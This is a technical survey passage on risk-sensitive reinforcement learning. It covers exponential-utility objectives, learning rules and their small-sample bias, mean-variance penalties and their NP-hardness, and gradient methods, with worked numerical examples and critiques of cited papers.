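*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example in which this changes the best policy. Every second step the agent enters a lottery with a prize of 7, which arrives one step later. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. With γ = 0.95, a risk-neutral agent always pays for the 80% chance. At λ = 1, the best plan is to take the 1 in the first four lotteries and pay for the 80% chance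 in all later ones. This plan has a certainty equivalent of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy, which always pays. Paying becomes the better choice once the risk parameter is below about 0.67, and λγ^t first falls below that at step 8, the fifth lottery.

Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, had already shown that the best policy for this objective need not be stationary, and remarked that the formulation implicitly treats the decision process as not sequential. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that the agent can ignore its history and choose actions using only the current state and the time. In a finite MDP, some optimal policy follows one fixed rule from a certain step onwards. Jaquette proved this first, but Bäuerle and colleagues found that one inequality in the original argument is false as stated, and they give a new proof. It uses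 the fact that a single stationary policy is optimal for every λ from 0 up to some positive threshold, and that λγ^t eventually falls below that threshold.

The policy that takes over is also risk-neutral optimal. If several policies tie for the highest mean, it has the lowest variance among them, and skew and higher moments break any remaining ties. With infinitely many states, there may be no policy that takes over.

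In practice the threshold is usually unknown. Researchers who assume a known model have therefore fixed a step k, used the risk-neutral policy from there on, and computed the earlier steps backwards. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, object that this ignores the caution left over at step k. The objection is correct, but the loss is easy to bound. If the discounted return from any state lies within a range of width B, then by Hoeffding's lemma the certainty equivalent at parameter λ is at most λB²/8 below the mean. Applied at step k and discounted back to the start, this limits the loss to

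λγ^{2k}B²/8

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, B is 10 and the loss at k = 20 is below 0.02 points. So the static problem is not hard for an agent that knows its MDP, but the agent needs one table per step and a policy that depends on the time step.

### Keeping lambda constant

Porteus (1975), in *On the Optimality of Structured Policies in Countable Stage Decision Processes*, gave conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal in a discounted problem with constant risk aversion. The equation behind this result replaces V_{γλ} on the right-hand side by V_λ, so that a single function V appears on both sides:

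V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−γλ V(s′)) ]

With θ = γλ and CE_θ for the certainty equivalent at parameter θ, the equation reads

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ CE_θ(V(s′)) ]

Thoppe and colleagues state their results in terms of θ, the parameter inside the nested equation. The matching parameter in the static utility is λ = θ/γ. The two are easy to confuse when γ is near 1 because they are almost equal, but at γ = 0.5, λ is twice θ.

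The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction: it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state. Raising every outcome of a gamble by d raises its certainty equivalent by exactly d, and raising each outcome by at most d raises it by at most d. The two certainty equivalents therefore differ by at most d, or γd after multiplication by γ. Choosing the best action cannot widen this gap. An agent can therefore start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly, and each sweep multiplies its error by at most γ, as in the risk-neutral case. At γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the error at least tenfold. The same structure lets an agent learn the solution from experience.

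This objective is now nested, and its value depends on when the agent learns the random outcomes. Suppose the two-coin prize of 16 arrives at step 2, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. The static certainty equivalent is 2.00 regardless of when the coins land. The nested value is also 2.00 if both land at step 1, but it falls to 1.93 if one lands at each step and to 1.91 if both land at step 2. The nested objective applies the same λ at every step, but the stakes of a later coin are larger because they have been discounted less when λ is applied.

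In this example the nested value never exceeds the static one, and Thoppe and colleagues prove that this holds for every stationary policy in every finite MDP. The static recursion evaluates the future with risk aversion γλ, while the nested equation uses the larger λ. Lower risk aversion gives a higher certainty equivalent, and repeating the comparison at each later step only adds to the difference. The value computed from the nested equation is therefore a lower bound on the static certainty equivalent of the resulting policy.

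The policy with the highest lower bound on its value is not necessarily the best policy. Thoppe and colleagues show this with a machine that alternates between a choice and a payout. Action A pays nothing immediately, then pays 4 with probability ½. Action B pays ½ immediately, then pays 4 with probability ¼. The values below are for λ = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Nested value | Static certainty equivalent |
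|---|---|---|
| Always A | 33.9 | 59.9 |
| Always B | 39.3 | 51.9 |

At λ = 1, a single round of B is worth more than a single round of A. The nested equation applies λ = 1 to every round, so B is better under it for every γ below 1. The static objective applies a λ close to zero to most of the later rounds, which favors A because its mean is higher (2 against 1.5 before discounting). A's advantage under the static objective grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a discount factor near 1 does not generally reconcile the two objectives.

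It does in some tasks that end. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) restate the condition that no reward is negative and that every stationary policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where rewards stop. If every policy takes at most K steps on average to get there, the best nested value and the best static value over stationary policies differ by at most K(1 − γ).

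That bound applies to the average of exp(−λG), not to values in units of return, and it can be loose. With K = 20 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.2. If the static certainty equivalent is 10 at λ = 0.1, the average of exp(−λG) is 0.37, so the bound allows up to 0.57 for the nested objective, which corresponds to a value of only 5.7. A small λ also brings the two values closer together. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap shrinks at least in proportion to λ, since both values approach the mean.

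### A 1% chance of disaster

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate the nested equation with an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has a normal state and a bad state, and γ is 0.9. In the normal state, the safe action gives a reward of 0 and keeps the agent there. The risky action gives a reward of 1 but leads to the bad state with probability 1%. The bad state gives a reward of −10 at every step forever, so its value is −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

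For a risk-neutral agent that always takes the risky action, the value Q satisfies

Q = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99Q − 0.01 × 100)

which gives Q = 0.1/0.109 = 0.917. Playing safe for one step and then taking the risky action is worth 0.9 × 0.917 = 0.826. The agent takes the risk.

Now let θ be 0.1 in the nested equation, and suppose that the safe action is best, so that the normal state is worth 0. The risky action is then worth

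1 − (0.9/0.1) × ln(0.99 × e⁰ + 0.01 × e¹⁰) = 1 − 9 × ln 221.25 = −47.59

As 0 is far above −47.59, the supposition was right, and the cautious agent never takes the risk.

The value −47.59 means that the agent regards a 1% chance of losing 100 points as equivalent to a sure loss of 54, although the average loss is 1. The equivalent loss is this large because the 1% probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, which is about 22,000. The mean-variance approximation adds θ/2 times the variance, 0.05 × 99, to the average loss and gets about 6, so it misses nearly all of the agent's caution. Few designers would want an agent this cautious, even though a θ of 0.1 does not look extreme.

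Much less caution is enough to change the decision. With the normal state worth 0, the risky action also comes out at 0 when

(0.9/θ) × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e^{100θ}) = 1

The left-hand side is 0.995 at θ = 0.0020, where the agent still takes the risk, and just above 1 at θ = 0.0021, where it chooses the safe action. The example's θ is therefore almost 50 times the threshold at which the agent switches. The threshold is this low because the risky action's average advantage is only 0.1 points per step. The mean-variance approximation works well here, giving a threshold of 0.0022.

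For the same MDP, the static objective instead uses a parameter that starts at λ = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 and shrinks by a tenth at every step. Under the static recursion, the best plan is to play safe for the first 38 steps, until λγ^t falls to about 0.002, and to take the risky action at every step from then on. An agent that follows this plan ends up in the bad state with probability 1.

Evaluated at step 0, the plan is better than playing safe forever by less than 0.01 points. The difference is this small because a loss of 100 points at step 38 counts as 1.8 points at step 0. An agent that restarted the calculation at step 38 with the original λ would keep playing safe.

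## Learning the exponential-utility value from experience

The nested equation averages exp(−γλV(s′)) over all possible next states and then takes a logarithm. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities sees only one next state at a time. Ordinary Q-learning copes with this easily, because its targets

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

scatter around the right value and the scatter averages out. With exponential utility the right value is −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λy)], and averaging the targets themselves gives a different number.

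### How the logarithm biases small samples

Suppose an agent with λ = 0.1 estimates the value of a coin flip that pays 11 or 0, whose true certainty equivalent is 4.06. It flips the coin m times, averages exp(−0.1 × payoff), and converts the result back with a logarithm. With one flip, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is the payoff itself and averages 5.5. This is the risk-neutral value, and an agent that used it would prefer the flip to a sure 5. With two flips, the estimate is 11 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time, and 4.06 otherwise, which averages 4.78. With ten flips, the average estimate is still about 0.13 too high.

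Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that for a risk-averse agent this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m but is optimistic at every sample size, which is the wrong direction for a safety method.

Rare disasters make the problem much worse. At λ = 0.1, the earlier 1% chance of losing 100 points is as bad as a sure loss of 54. A sample of 20 contains no disaster 82% of the time, and the agent then estimates the loss at zero. If the sample contains one disaster, the estimate is 70. The average estimate is about 13.

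### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Thoppe and colleagues give two learning rules that average exp(−λy) first and take the logarithm afterwards. One keeps a second table, g, for the average:

g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + ζ [ exp(−λy) − g(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ −(1/λ) ln g(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]

The rule is called "two-timescale" because the step size η shrinks faster than ζ, so Q changes little while g adjusts to it.

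The other rule needs only one table. It stores x(s, a) = exp(−λQ(s, a)) in place of Q:

x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + η [ exp(−λr) · (min over a′ of x(s′, a′))^γ − x(s, a) ]

The target here is exp(−λy) again, written in terms of x. At the end, the agent recovers Q as −(1/λ) ln x.

Thoppe and colleagues warn that mixing the old x and its target by multiplication, as x^(1−η) · target^η, brings the bias back, even though the nested equation is a contraction on the logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns this rule into Q ← Q + η(y − Q), which is ordinary risk-neutral Q-learning.

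Both of their rules converge with probability 1 to the solution of the nested equation if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. They also prove that the expected error of the two-table rule after n updates falls almost as fast as 1/√n when samples are drawn independently. The one-table rule needs less computation per step and has only one step size to tune, but it is harder to analyse because the equation contracts errors in ln x while the update acts on x. They prove the 1/√n rate for this rule only in a simplified version with a single number to learn. Naskar and colleagues have since bounded the error of both rules for samples from one continuous run.

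Even without the bias, the estimate still depends on rare samples. For the risky action in the earlier two-state MDP, with λ = 0.111 and the normal state's value fixed at 0, exp(−λy) is 0.9 after an ordinary step and about 19,700 after a fall into the bad state. Estimating the action's value to within about one point takes roughly 8,000 tries, including about 80 falls. A risk-neutral agent needs only about 80 tries for the same accuracy.

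### Gradient steps and random sample sizes

A single table of ordinary Q-values is enough if the agent changes the loss function. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach for undiscounted tasks that eventually end. Ordinary Q-learning takes gradient steps on the squared error, whose average is smallest at the mean. They replace it with

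ℓ(δ) = δ + (exp(−λδ) − 1)/λ

where δ = y − Q(s, a). The average of this loss is smallest at the certainty equivalent, and the gradient step is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ 1 − exp(−λδ) ]

This is the transformed temporal-difference rule of Shen and colleagues with an exponential curve. The curve violates the slope limits that Shen and colleagues' convergence proof requires, so Su and colleagues prove convergence on the condition that δ stays within a fixed range. If δ leaves that range, the algorithm sets the value to minus infinity.

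This can be the right answer. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the task ends after each step with probability ½. The expected return is −2, but for λ of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 or more, E[exp(−λG)] is infinite, so the agent prefers any finite certain loss to the gamble. But an error outside the range can also come from bad luck, and Su and colleagues leave open how to tell the two cases apart.

In two small test problems, a cliff walk and a gambling game, the method matched a linear-programming solution after about 20,000 samples. The experiments also compared two cliff-walking policies learned for different levels of a related tail measure. Over 48,000 simulated runs, the more cautious policy had an average return of 1.92 and the less cautious one −0.07. The more cautious policy also avoided negative returns, so it is better even at the less cautious level, and the two policies cannot both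 be optimal.

*Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) uses multi-level Monte Carlo to remove the bias. The agent draws a random number of next states from a simulator, usually a few and occasionally many, and weights the larger draws so that the bias cancels on average. Wang and Delage prove convergence for a broad class of risk measures in tasks that never end. The method needs repeated draws from the same state and action, which a real-world robot can rarely get. They also propose a rule that learns from single transitions, but so far only experiments support its convergence.

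### A variational critic and its missing caution

Tables do not scale to large problems, so Jonnalagadda and colleagues learn a critic, an approximate value function, from a fixed set of features. To avoid the logarithm of an average, they use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let U(s′) be the certainty equivalent of continuing from s′, p the true distribution of next states, and q any other distribution. In units of return, the inequality reads

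−(1/λ) ln E_p[exp(−λU)] ≤ E_q[U] + KL(q‖p)/λ

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q departs from p. The two sides are equal when q exaggerates the bad outcomes by exactly the right amount. For the coin flip at λ = 0.1, this q puts probability ¾ on the payoff of 0. The average payoff under q is 2.75, the divergence term adds 1.31, and the sum is the correct 4.06.

The algorithm trains q to predict the transitions the agent observes, so q approaches p instead. The divergence is then zero and the right-hand side is 5.5, the risk-neutral value. The algorithm also estimates the divergence from the log-likelihood of the observed next state, which leaves the entropy of the transitions in the value. For the coin, this adds (ln 2)/0.1 = 6.9, so the critic's estimate for the flip is 12.4, more than the best payoff.

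Jonnalagadda and colleagues state both biases and show that they vanish if the next state is certain. They also note that with a perfect transition model, the critic performs standard temporal-difference learning on a reward shifted by the entropy. For a risk-averse agent, this shift is a bonus for unpredictable transitions. Their convergence theorem does not address these biases, because it concerns the distance to the minimum of the critic's training loss, not to the true value.

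The actor, which holds the policy, creates two variants of it by shifting all the current parameters at once, by a small amount in a random direction for one and by the same amount in the opposite direction for the other. It runs both variants and moves the parameters towards the one with the higher estimated certainty equivalent. This update doesn't require computing a gradient through the critic.

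The table gives results for λ = 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The baselines are other risk-sensitive methods, most of which learn a distribution of returns. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task and measure | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk, steps to goal | 17.0 ± 1.6 | 15.5 ± 0.7 | 15.0 ± 0.0 | 14.2 ± 1.6 |
| Windy grid, steps to goal | 18.0 ± 0.9 | 18.1 ± 1.7 | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 17.4 ± 2.4 |
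| Electricity network, total reward | −182 | −170 | −242 | −492 |
| Share portfolio, return 2021–2023 | +22% | −90% | −85% | +47% |
| Share portfolio, largest drawdown | 23% | 130% | 213% | 19% |

On the cliff walk, the risk-averse agent kept furthest from the edge. The environment's transitions are deterministic, so the only risk came from the randomness of the policy. Q-learning with exponential utility showed the same pattern, taking 20.5 steps when risk-averse and 15.5 when risk-seeking. It had no entropy bonus, which would also have produced longer and more variable routes.

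The portfolio results look like the best evidence for the method, but they do not establish that exponential utility caused the risk-averse agents to do better. Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained on share prices from 2013 to 2019 and chose λ on data from 2020. In the test period, the agents with the three risk-averse settings all made money, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents borrowed heavily and lost at least half their wealth. However, a small investor cannot affect how unpredictable the market is. If the prices make up the state, the entropy term is the same for every policy, and with a perfect transition model the critic would rank policies by average reward alone.

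Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. At λ = 0.1, the reported gain is 46% and the reported Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) is −0.86, but a portfolio that gains 46% must have a positive average return and therefore a positive Sharpe ratio.

In a diabetes simulator, the risk-averse agent kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable when it could observe only the current level. A risk-neutral actor-critic drove the glucose level to zero. That baseline was limited to the same simple critic and to learning only from fresh data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a full-strength risk-neutral method would do.

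### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method can skip the value function and adjust the policy from whole runs. The gradient of the static certainty equivalent is

−(1/λ) E[ exp(−λG) ∇ ln π(run) ] / E[ exp(−λG) ]

where ∇ ln π(run) is the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. At λ = 0.1, a run that returns 100 points less than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few bad runs determine most updates.

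Actor-critic methods reduce this variance by estimating the value of single actions. Enders and colleagues adapted the soft actor-critic algorithm in 2024 to make agents more robust to changes in their environment, and Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco introduced a model-based variant in 2025. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) derive a gradient for deterministic policies that follows the slope of the certainty equivalent with respect to the action, with no exponential weight on the action. The exact gradient also gives more weight to states that the policy would reach under a pessimistic model of the environment. Their practical algorithm drops this weighting and uses the states in its stored data. They prove that if the policy has a separate parameter for each state, a small enough step still improves it.

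The algorithm was tested on three simulated robots, a swimmer, a half-cheetah and an ant, with zero-mean noise added to the reward in one region of each environment. Over ten training runs per task, the agent mostly stayed out of the noisy regions. It outperformed an earlier exponential-utility actor-critic on all three robots. Compared with a method that penalises the variance of rewards, it did about equally well on the swimmer and half-cheetah and better on the ant.

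### Risk-seeking training of language models

Exponential utility has also reached language-model training, with the opposite sign. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, modify GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their weight for a response with reward r is

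A = −(1/λ) [ exp(−λr) / (group average of exp(−λr)) − 1 ]

with λ below zero. The purpose is exploration. Ordinary training tends to reinforce solutions that the model already favours, which raises the chance that one response is correct but can reduce the variety among many.

For example, in a group of 16 responses that score 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, a single correct response gets a weight of 0.94 in ordinary training and 2.89 at λ = −4. If 15 are correct, the single failure gets −0.94 in ordinary training but only −0.25 at λ = −4. So λ = −4 makes the model learn more from rare successes and less from rare failures. Setting λ = +4 reverses this and gives the single failure a weight of −2.89. This suits a designer worried about rare bad answers, although the model still learns nothing about failures from a group that has none.

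On six mathematics benchmarks, the risk-seeking version raised the chance that at least one of several responses was correct, and kept or improved single-response accuracy. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which reveal text over several steps, and lets the weighting depend on what the model has revealed so far.

### Signs of failure in practice

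Exploding targets are the easiest failure to spot. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −10 at every step forever gives a state a value of −1,000. At λ = 0.1 its exponential is e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, which overflows a standard 32-bit float, whose limit is near 10³⁸. Large positive returns instead shrink the exponentials to zero, so the gradients vanish and learning stops without an error message.

Granados and Pacheco demonstrated both problems in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. A network that learned the exponentials directly succeeded at only one of four risk settings. A network that learned the logarithm instead, with rescaled and clipped gradients, succeeded at all four. However, rescaling may make the agent less cautious if the scale depends on the current batch of data, because batches that contain a disaster then count for less than they should.

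A wrong sign is harder to notice because training can look stable. Many critics learn the scaled value −λU, and for a risk-averse agent the action with the highest scaled value is the worst one. Jonnalagadda and colleagues therefore divide by −λ before comparing policies. Granados and Pacheco's robot agent keeps two critics and, to be conservative, uses the larger scaled value when risk-averse. But their printed formula for discrete actions takes the maximum over actions regardless of the sign of the risk parameter, so copying it literally would train a risk-averse agent to choose badly. Testing the agent on a choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a guaranteed reward of 2 is enough to reveal the mistake.

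The agent may also stop pursuing its task. In a grid world where each move loses 1 point and falling off a cliff loses 10, Granados and Pacheco's agent took a longer, safer route at λ = 1 but could not reach the goal at λ = 10. They attribute the failure to exploding values, but the objective itself might also explain it. With their discount factor of 0.85, wandering forever loses only 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 points, and an extremely cautious agent could rationally prefer that to any route with a chance of a fall. In a grid this small, solving the nested equation with the true probabilities would show whether the objective is responsible. If the exact solution also avoids the goal, better numerical methods will not help, and the designer has to lower λ or change the rewards.

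## Penalising the variance of the total return

Few designers can say what a λ of 0.1 means for their task. A more direct way to ask for caution is to put a price on the spread of the return:

maximise E[G] − κ Var(G)

The variance weight κ says how much average return the agent should give up to remove one unit of variance. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit v instead of a price:

maximise E[G] subject to Var(G) ≤ v

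The first line is the penalised form and the second is the constrained form. Both are static objectives. Harry Markowitz introduced the same trade-off for share portfolios in 1952, and it remains popular because it needs only the mean and variance, which are familiar statistics. Prashanth and Fu prefer the constrained form because a limit is often easier to interpret than a weight. In traffic control, for example, the limit caps how much delays may vary.

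### A free gamble that the agent refuses

A variance penalty counts returns above the mean against the agent as well as returns below it. Suppose κ is 0.3 and the agent can choose either a certain return of 0 or an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. The agent therefore chooses the certain 0, even though the gamble can never return less. With this κ, it rejects any such gamble in which the probability of 10 is below 2/3.

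No agent that maximises the expectation of an increasing utility would do this. Quadratic utility, which also depends only on mean and variance, is a different objective:

E[G − qG²] = E[G] − q Var(G) − q(E[G])²

It has an extra penalty on the mean itself. As long as all returns lie below its peak, the agent accepts the free gamble.

The two objectives are nevertheless closely related. The average squared distance of G from a number y is smallest when y is the mean, where it equals the variance. Therefore

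E[G] − κ Var(G) = max over y of E[ G − κ(G − y)² ]

For a fixed y, the expression in brackets is a quadratic utility with its peak at y + 1/(2κ). A mean-variance agent thus acts like a quadratic-utility agent whose peak moves with its own average return. At κ = 0.3, utility falls as the return rises beyond 1.67 above that average, so the agent may even throw reward away in the middle of a run. If all possible returns lie within a range of width B, a κ of at most 1/(2B) prevents this.

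### Randomising and remembering

When the variance of the return is limited, an agent can sometimes get a higher mean return by randomising between actions. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example with a single decision. Action a always returns 0, action b has a return with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance limit is ½. A deterministic agent has to take a. An agent that takes b with probability p, and a otherwise, has a mean return of p and a variance of 2p − p², so it can raise p to 0.29 and stay within the limit.

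Randomising in this way never improves the penalised objective. The best policy always takes b when κ is below 1 and always takes a when κ is above 1. Mixing two policies adds variance whenever their mean returns differ, so a mixture never scores higher than the better of its parts. A designer who tries many values of κ can therefore miss policies that are optimal under a variance limit.

Memory helps in both forms of the objective. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and in the second the agent chooses a reward of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can always finish with a total of exactly 1, with zero variance. Under a variance limit, even irrelevant memories are useful to an agent that cannot randomise, because it can base its choice on the outcome of an earlier chance event.

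### A recursion for the variance

Computing the variance of a fixed policy is easy. In 1982 Matthew Sobel derived a Bellman-type equation for it. Write G = r + γG′, and suppose that the state and action fix the reward r. Then r adds no variance, and Var(G) = γ² Var(G′). The variance of G′ has two parts, the average variance within each possible next state and the variance between the averages of those states:

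Var(s) = γ² Σ p(s′ | s) Var(s′) + γ² Σ p(s′ | s) (V(s′) − V̄)²

where V̄ is the average of V(s′). As Xia (2017) points out in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, this is an ordinary value equation with discount factor γ² and the last term as its reward.

The earlier prize of 16 for two heads gives a check, without discounting. After a first head the mean is 8 and the variance is 64, and after a first tail both are 0. The variance within the two states averages 32 and the variance between their means is 16, so the total variance is 48. Computing it directly from a one-in-four chance of 16 gives the same number.

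An agent can also learn the variance from experience. It keeps one table for V and another for the second moment, M(s) = E[G²], which satisfies

M(s) = r² + 2γr Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′) + γ² Σ p(s′ | s) M(s′)

Prashanth and Fu note that the equations for V and M together form a contraction, so temporal-difference learning can estimate both, which gives the variance as M − V².

### Why the recursion cannot choose actions

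The theorem of Marthe and colleagues implies that backward recursion can miss the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance. This happens because the variance includes a term that depends on how the mean returns of different states compare.

Take κ = 0.02 and the choice between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0. On its own, the flip scores 5.5 − 0.02 × 30.25 = 4.90, so the agent prefers the sure 5. Now suppose the agent faces this choice only half the time and otherwise receives 40. Evaluated from the start, the two plans compare as follows.

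| Plan | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 5 | 22.50 | 306.25 | 16.38 |
| Flip the coin | 22.75 | 312.69 | 16.50 |

The flip is now better. Its higher mean brings the poor branch slightly closer to the rich one, which offsets more than half of the variance the coin adds. An agent that works backwards would choose the sure 5 before taking the 40 into account, and so miss the best plan.

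Xia found that policy iteration still works if the designer prescribes the mean return from every state, because the term between states then no longer depends on what the agent does later. The agent can minimise variance by choosing separately in each state among the actions that keep the prescribed mean. This is useful for breaking ties between policies with equal means, but in most MDPs few policies, if any, match an arbitrary set of prescribed means exactly.

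### Finding the best policy is NP-hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that no method, with or without backward recursion, can find the best policy under a variance limit in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof takes the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into an MDP.

1. The run begins with a coin toss. On tails it ends immediately with a return of 0.
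2. On heads the agent passes through one state per integer. In the state for the integer n, it chooses a reward of +n or −n.
3. The designer asks whether any policy has a variance of zero.

Since tails gives 0, zero variance requires that heads also gives 0 every time. This is possible only if the integers the agent adds and the integers it subtracts have equal sums, which solves the puzzle. With 3, 5 and 8, it can choose +3, +5 and −8. With 3, 5 and 9, the totals closest to 0 are 1 and −1, and either gives a variance of ¼. A fast method for finding zero-variance policies would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

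The result holds for both deterministic and randomised policies, whether they use the whole history or only the state and the reward so far. But the difficulty comes from large numbers. If all rewards are integers between −K and K, the reward so far takes at most 2KH + 1 values in H steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore offer "pseudopolynomial" algorithms, whose running time is polynomial in K rather than in the number of digits needed to write K.

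These algorithms use linear programs whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state with each accumulated reward and taking each action. The mean and the second moment are linear in these probabilities, but the variance is not, because it subtracts the square of the mean. With the mean fixed at m, a variance limit v becomes the linear condition E[G²] ≤ v + m². Solving the program then shows exactly whether a policy with that mean and at most that variance exists. To find the lowest variance for a mean of at least m, the algorithm solves one such program for each small interval of possible means. The answer is accurate up to a small error in both the mean and the variance. If the rewards are not integers, the algorithm first rounds them to a grid.

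A known MDP with 100 states, 50 steps and integer rewards between −10 and 10 has about 100,000 pairs of state and accumulated reward, which is manageable, so I don't think the theorem is a reason to avoid variance in small problems. However, if the agent's policy can depend only on the state and the time, the problem stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

### The gradient needs two independent runs

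When the MDP is large or unknown, researchers usually settle for a local optimum and adjust the policy's parameters by gradient steps. As before, ∇ ln π(run) is the direction that makes a run's actions more likely. The gradients of the first two moments are

∇E[G] = E[ G ∇ ln π(run) ] and ∇E[G²] = E[ G² ∇ ln π(run) ]

and the gradient of the variance is

∇Var(G) = ∇E[G²] − 2 E[G] ∇E[G]

One run gives an unbiased estimate of each expectation, but the last term is a product of two expectations. If the agent uses the same run for both factors, it encounters the double-sampling problem, because it estimates the expectation of a product instead of the product of two expectations.

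The error can reverse the sign of the gradient. If one run is used for every term, the estimate becomes G² ∇ ln π − 2G² ∇ ln π = −G² ∇ ln π, which on average points towards a smaller second moment instead of a larger variance. Suppose the agent flips the coin with probability ½ and otherwise takes the sure 5. Raising the probability of flipping increases the variance at a rate of 30.25, but the one-run estimate averages −35.5, so the penalty would push the agent towards the gamble.

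With a simulator, the agent can run the policy twice from the start and use one run for each factor. This is harder for methods that update after every step, because the recursion for the second moment includes the gradient of each next state's value. Some researchers avoid the problem by penalising the variance of individual rewards, which is a different objective.

### Three early solutions

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, replaced the second run with a running average over earlier runs. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) set out the updates in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, a tutorial. For the penalised form they amount to

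m ← m + ζ(G − m)

θ ← θ + η [ G − κ(G² − 2mG) ] ∇ ln π(run)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. As in the two-timescale rule for exponential utility, η shrinks faster than ζ. For a variance limit the agent also tracks the variance, and the penalty depends on how far the variance exceeds the limit. Apart from a term that does not depend on the run, the square bracket is G − κ(G − m)², the quadratic utility from the identity above.

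Tamar and colleagues proved convergence to a local optimum and tested the method on a portfolio with a safe asset and a riskier one that the investor could not sell before maturity. Maximising the average return gave a risky policy with the highest gains. Limiting the variance to 20 gave smaller gains with less risk. Maximising the Sharpe ratio produced an agent that almost never bought the risky asset. Tamar and colleagues suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent. The method is simple, but it learns only from complete runs, and Petrik and Ghavamzadeh warn that its gradient estimates become noisier as runs get longer.

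Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh addressed discounted tasks in 2013 with an actor-critic method, which the tutorial also describes. The agent follows two policies in parallel, the current one and a copy with all its parameters slightly shifted. For each policy, critics update their estimates of the mean and second moment of the return after every step. The differences between the two sets of estimates give the gradients of the mean and second moment. Computing the variance gradient also requires the mean itself, which comes from the current policy's critic. A third, slower update raises the penalty on variance while the variance is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. The agent no longer has to wait for a run to end before updating, but it needs a second stream of experience and three step sizes that shrink at different rates. Prashanth and Fu add that shifting the parameters ignores the structure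 of the MDP.

In 2018 Xie and colleagues removed the product altogether by means of Fenchel duality, a way of rewriting a convex function as a maximum over straight lines. For the square of the mean this gives

(E[G])² = max over y of [ 2yE[G] − y² ]

With y fixed, only single expectations remain, so one run is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. The agent alternates between improving y and improving the policy. Substituting this expression into the mean-variance objective gives the same maximum over y as before, so their method and the running average of Tamar and colleagues are more similar than they appear.

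### How bad a local optimum can be

All three methods aim for a local optimum, and with a variance penalty that can be a terrible policy. Let κ be 0.3 again and let the agent choose between a sure 0 and a sure 10. Neither option carries any risk, and the sure 10 is obviously better. But a policy that picks the 10 with probability p has a variance of 100p(1 − p), all of it from its own random choice, and it scores

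10p − 30p(1 − p)

For p below one third, this objective falls as p rises. An untrained agent that chooses evenly among ten actions, one with a reward of 10 and the others 0, starts at p = 0.1. Following the exact gradient, it learns to avoid the only rewarded action. Training with κ = 0 at first and raising it later prevents this particular failure, because the agent already favours the rewarded action when the penalty is introduced.

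### Alternating between a target and a policy

The same identity yields an algorithm for a known MDP. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call y the "pseudo mean". For a fixed y, the agent adds to the state the quantity c, which is y minus the reward so far, and solves

V_h(s, c) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′, c − r(s, a)) ], with V_{H+1}(s, c) = −κc²

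by ordinary backward recursion. It then sets y to the mean return of the resulting policy and repeats. The score rises with every change of policy, and in a finite MDP the procedure stops after finitely many rounds at a local optimum. Xia and Yu also prove that some deterministic policy is globally optimal for the penalised form, although it generally has to remember past reward.

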